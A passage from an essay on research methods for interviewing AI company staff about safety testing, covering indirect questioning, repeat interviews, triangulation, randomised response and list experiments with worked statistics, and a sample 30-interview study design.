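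When the interviewer does ask for a verdict, it can help to cite an outside critic. Solarino and Aguinis suggest asking the respondent why a newspaper disagreed with them, which challenges the respondent without showing that the interviewer doubts them. An interviewer at an AI company could ask, "A former employee called the culture broken. Why might they think so?" If the respondent avoids a question, the interviewer can rephrase it, but too many questions on the same subject may suggest that the interviewer didn't understand the first answer.

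Asking about colleagues is another way to learn about opinions that people don't want to admit to. An interviewer might ask, "Of the ten people you work with most closely, how many think the last round of safety tests was rushed?" Suppose 20 per cent of respondents say they think so themselves, but respondents estimate, on average, that 50 per cent of their colleagues do. Respondents may be hiding their own opinions, but they may also be wrong about their colleagues, or the more worried colleagues may have refused to be interviewed.

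Such a gap is a reason to investigate further, but it can't show how many people are hiding something. Several respondents may also have the same outspoken colleague in mind. The interviewer should therefore ask what the colleagues said or did, without asking for their names.

### Asking again, and asking people who have left

Repeat interviews help with faulty memory and hindsight. An engineer who sees a new model's test results in July may sincerely remember having expected them, but a researcher who asked in January which tests the model would fail can compare that answer with the results. A second interview also shows whether someone kept an opinion after changing jobs or managers. But people drop out, and those who stay may repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent. Busy people may not agree to a second interview. Only a few of the researchers who wrote to Solarino and Aguinis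 had got one, though some had asked their remaining questions by email or phone.

One of Solarino and Aguinis's respondents found that honesty was less of a problem with executives who had retired or left, and with senior managers just below the top. This is a reason to also interview the people who report to an AI company's leaders.

Former employees aren't neutral either, even if they own no shares and have signed no restrictive contract. In the German survey, those who had been given an exit interview felt more attached to their former employer and were less willing to complain about it. König and colleagues think the interview made them feel fairly treated. Another possible explanation is that employers offer exit interviews mainly to people who leave on good terms. Either way, researchers should ask how someone left as well as why.

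The fairest comparison is between current and former staff who worked on the same project at the same time. If the researcher asks about the company in general, a former employee may describe problems the company has since fixed.

### Checking whether loyalty predicts the answer

Researchers can also use Mael and Ashforth's six statements to measure how strongly people identify with their organisation, and check whether those with high scores answer differently. The statements should come at the end of the interview, because they remind people that they belong to the organisation, which could change their later answers.

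This check needs far more people than most interview studies have. In Ploeger and Bisel's experiment, how strongly people identified with their employer explained about 2 per cent of the variation in how much they defended it, a correlation of about 0.14. A study would need roughly 390 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that correlation at the usual significance threshold. With 30 people, it would have the same chance only if the correlation were about 0.5. A small study that finds no link therefore can't rule out an effect of loyalty.

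### Checking answers against documents and behaviour

Of these techniques, only triangulation can show that an answer is wrong. Solarino and Aguinis report that researchers checked executives' stories against company files and asked lower-level managers for their version. They heard that some executives made the story mostly about themselves, while others remembered it differently. Ma, Seidl and McNulty (2020) suggest drawing on publicly available information when executives try to manage the interviewer's impression of them.

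Documents have their own biases and gaps. Staff who expect lawyers or journalists to read a test report may write it cautiously, and a worry that people discussed only over lunch will leave no record. Asking what people have actually done can fill some of these gaps. For example, if managers say that anyone can stop a release, the researcher can ask when somebody last did. The main difficulty is getting access, since the company owns most of the records.

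### Hiding individual answers with randomised response

Some survey techniques hide a respondent's answer even from the interviewer. One is randomised response, which Höglinger and Jann say Warner introduced in 1965. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many employees have kept quiet about a safety problem. Each respondent draws one of ten cards without showing it. Seven cards read "I have kept quiet about a safety problem", and three read "I have never kept quiet about a safety problem". The respondent says only "yes" or "no", so the researcher doesn't know which statement the answer refers to.

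The researcher does know the odds. If π is the share of people who have kept quiet, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.30 + 0.40π

If 42 per cent say "yes", the estimated share who kept quiet is (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.30, or 30 per cent. The protection is good but incomplete. Among 100 people, 42 say "yes" and 21 of those (0.7 × 30) have kept quiet, so a "yes" raises the chance that a particular person kept quiet from 30 to 50 per cent.

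The cards also add a lot of noise. With n respondents, the standard error is:

√(0.42 × 0.58 / n) / 0.40

The standard error is about 9 percentage points with 200 respondents and 25 points with 25. With 25 people, an approximate 95 per cent interval would run from below zero to 78 per cent, which is too wide to be useful. Asking 25 people directly would give a standard error of about 9 points, if they told the truth.

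Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, tested a version of the technique against a real vote. They telephoned people who had voted in Mississippi in 2011, when the ballot included an anti-abortion amendment. In the randomised version, respondents tossed a coin and said "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Of those who answered, 68.5 per cent said "yes". This implies that 37 per cent had voted for the amendment ((0.685 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.37) and 63 per cent against it. The table gives the same simple calculation for the other methods, without adjusting for who took part.

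| Method | Did not answer | Estimated vote against the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 19% | 40% |
| List experiment | About 2% | 44% |
| Randomised response | 13% | 63% |
| Official result in the counties studied | – | 65% |

This is an impressive result, but the researchers had chosen counties where they expected many people to hide their vote. Some respondents also seemed confused. Everyone should have answered "yes" to a practice question about whether they had voted at all, but about 8 per cent said "no". An excess of 8 points in "no" answers to the main question would have raised the estimated vote against the amendment by 16 points, because the formula doubles it. Rosenfeld and colleagues looked for such a pattern across counties and didn't find one.

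Höglinger and Jann ran a stricter test by comparing people's answers with their behaviour. Their 6,152 online participants played dice games in which they could cheat to win $2, then said whether they had been honest. None of the three variants of randomised response worked better overall than asking directly. One variant got more cheaters to admit cheating, but also wrongly counted honest people as cheaters. Researchers who looked only at the total would have mistaken those errors for candour. In a study of an AI company, such errors could make it seem that staff were hiding safety problems when they weren't.

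### List experiments

In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides people into two groups and asks how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group sees, say, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus "I have kept quiet about a safety problem". If the averages are 1.7 and 1.9, the difference of 0.2 gives an estimate that 20 per cent have kept quiet. Anyone who answers "five" still reveals that they kept quiet, so researchers try to choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of one person.

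In a Kenyan survey that Blair and colleagues describe, a list question and a direct question gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a politician, but the list question gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had voted for someone because of the money. Across 54 studies, *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* (2019) found that people were on average 8.9 percentage points more likely to select a sensitive statement in a list than when asked directly. Some of this increase may come from mistakes. Wolter and Diekmann warn in *False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* that such techniques can count "innocent" people as "guilty".

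List experiments are even noisier than randomised response. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents, a typical list experiment has a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. With 30 respondents, their formula gives a standard error of about 34 points. They found that a question's sensitivity usually biases direct answers by less than 10 points, so a small list experiment would normally add more error than it removes. Neither technique helps when respondents deceive themselves.

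Both techniques therefore suit large surveys, not small interview studies. Anthropic's August poll of 1,334 staff would have been large enough, because that many people would reduce the standard error in the card example to about 3 points.

### A study of 30 staff at one AI company

Suppose a team wants to know whether an AI company finished its planned safety tests before its last major release, and whether staff expect such tests to catch a dangerous model. The team might plan thirty interviews, but that number is a practical choice rather than a scientific threshold. *How many interviews do I need?* examined 562 qualitative studies and found that the number of interviews varied considerably, often with little explanation.

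The team first asks the company for the test plan, the dated results and the record of the release decision. It then finds people through public profiles and published papers and invites them directly, so that managers neither choose the respondents nor learn who agreed. If the company refuses to share its records, the team can use public documents instead, but should tell readers.

| Order | Whom to ask | Interviews |
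|---|---|---|
| 1 | Former staff who worked on the release | 6 |
| 2 | Staff who test models for safety | 8 |
| 3 | Engineers and product staff outside the safety teams | 8 |
| 4 | Managers and executives who approve releases | 4 |
| 5 | People likely to disagree with what the team has heard so far | 4 |

This order follows Solarino and Aguinis, who recommend starting with people outside the researchers' own network who can challenge their assumptions. Executives come late because the team will know more by then. The last four places guard against interviewing only people who think alike. This tends to happen when researchers rely on recommendations or on whoever is available, as about three quarters of those in Solarino and Aguinis's survey had done.

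Each interview starts with the person's account of the release, because the team can check a recalled event. It then covers the technology, what the company did, whether it acted well, what colleagues think, and finally the identification statements. An outside interviewer asks the main questions in the same order every time, because 30 people are too few to test different orders. An AI-led interview would be cheaper, but the company's own model should not conduct it. Six months later, the team re-interviews everyone who is willing.

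| What someone says | What to check it against |
|---|---|
| "We finished the planned tests." | The test plan and the dates of the results |
| "Anyone can stop a release." | Past delays, and who asked for them |
| "I raised the problem at the time." | A dated message, or another person at the meeting |
| "The next model will pass this test." | The result, at the second interview |
| "AI could kill everyone." | Earlier statements, which can show only how long the person has believed it |

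The team should publish its questions, funding, recruitment methods and links to the company. Researchers often leave these out. *Transparency and replicability in qualitative research* (Aguinis and Solarino, 2019) examined 52 management articles based on elite interviews. None explicitly said how close the researchers were to the organisation, and none gave enough detail for others to repeat the study. Readers need these details even if they agree with Ma and colleagues, who reject replicability as a standard for such interviews. *Elite Interviewing in Political Science* (Tuncel, 2026) found that 26 per cent of 145 articles didn't give the number of interviewees and 71 per cent didn't discuss how the researchers had recruited them.

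Tuncel also argues that the people who can't be interviewed may be as informative as those who can. Suppose the team invites 75 people, of whom 30 take part, 20 refuse and 25 never reply. If 12 of the 30 say testing was rushed, that is 40 per cent of those interviewed. The share among all 75 could be anywhere from 16 per cent, if none of the others agree, to 76 per cent, if they all do. Readers couldn't work out that range without the number of invitations.

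The team should report how many people in each group refused or didn't reply, along with any reasons they gave. It should also report how many interviewees skipped a question or withdrew a quotation, and whether the company discouraged anyone from taking part. If a group is so small that a manager could use these figures to work out who had talked, the team should combine it with another.
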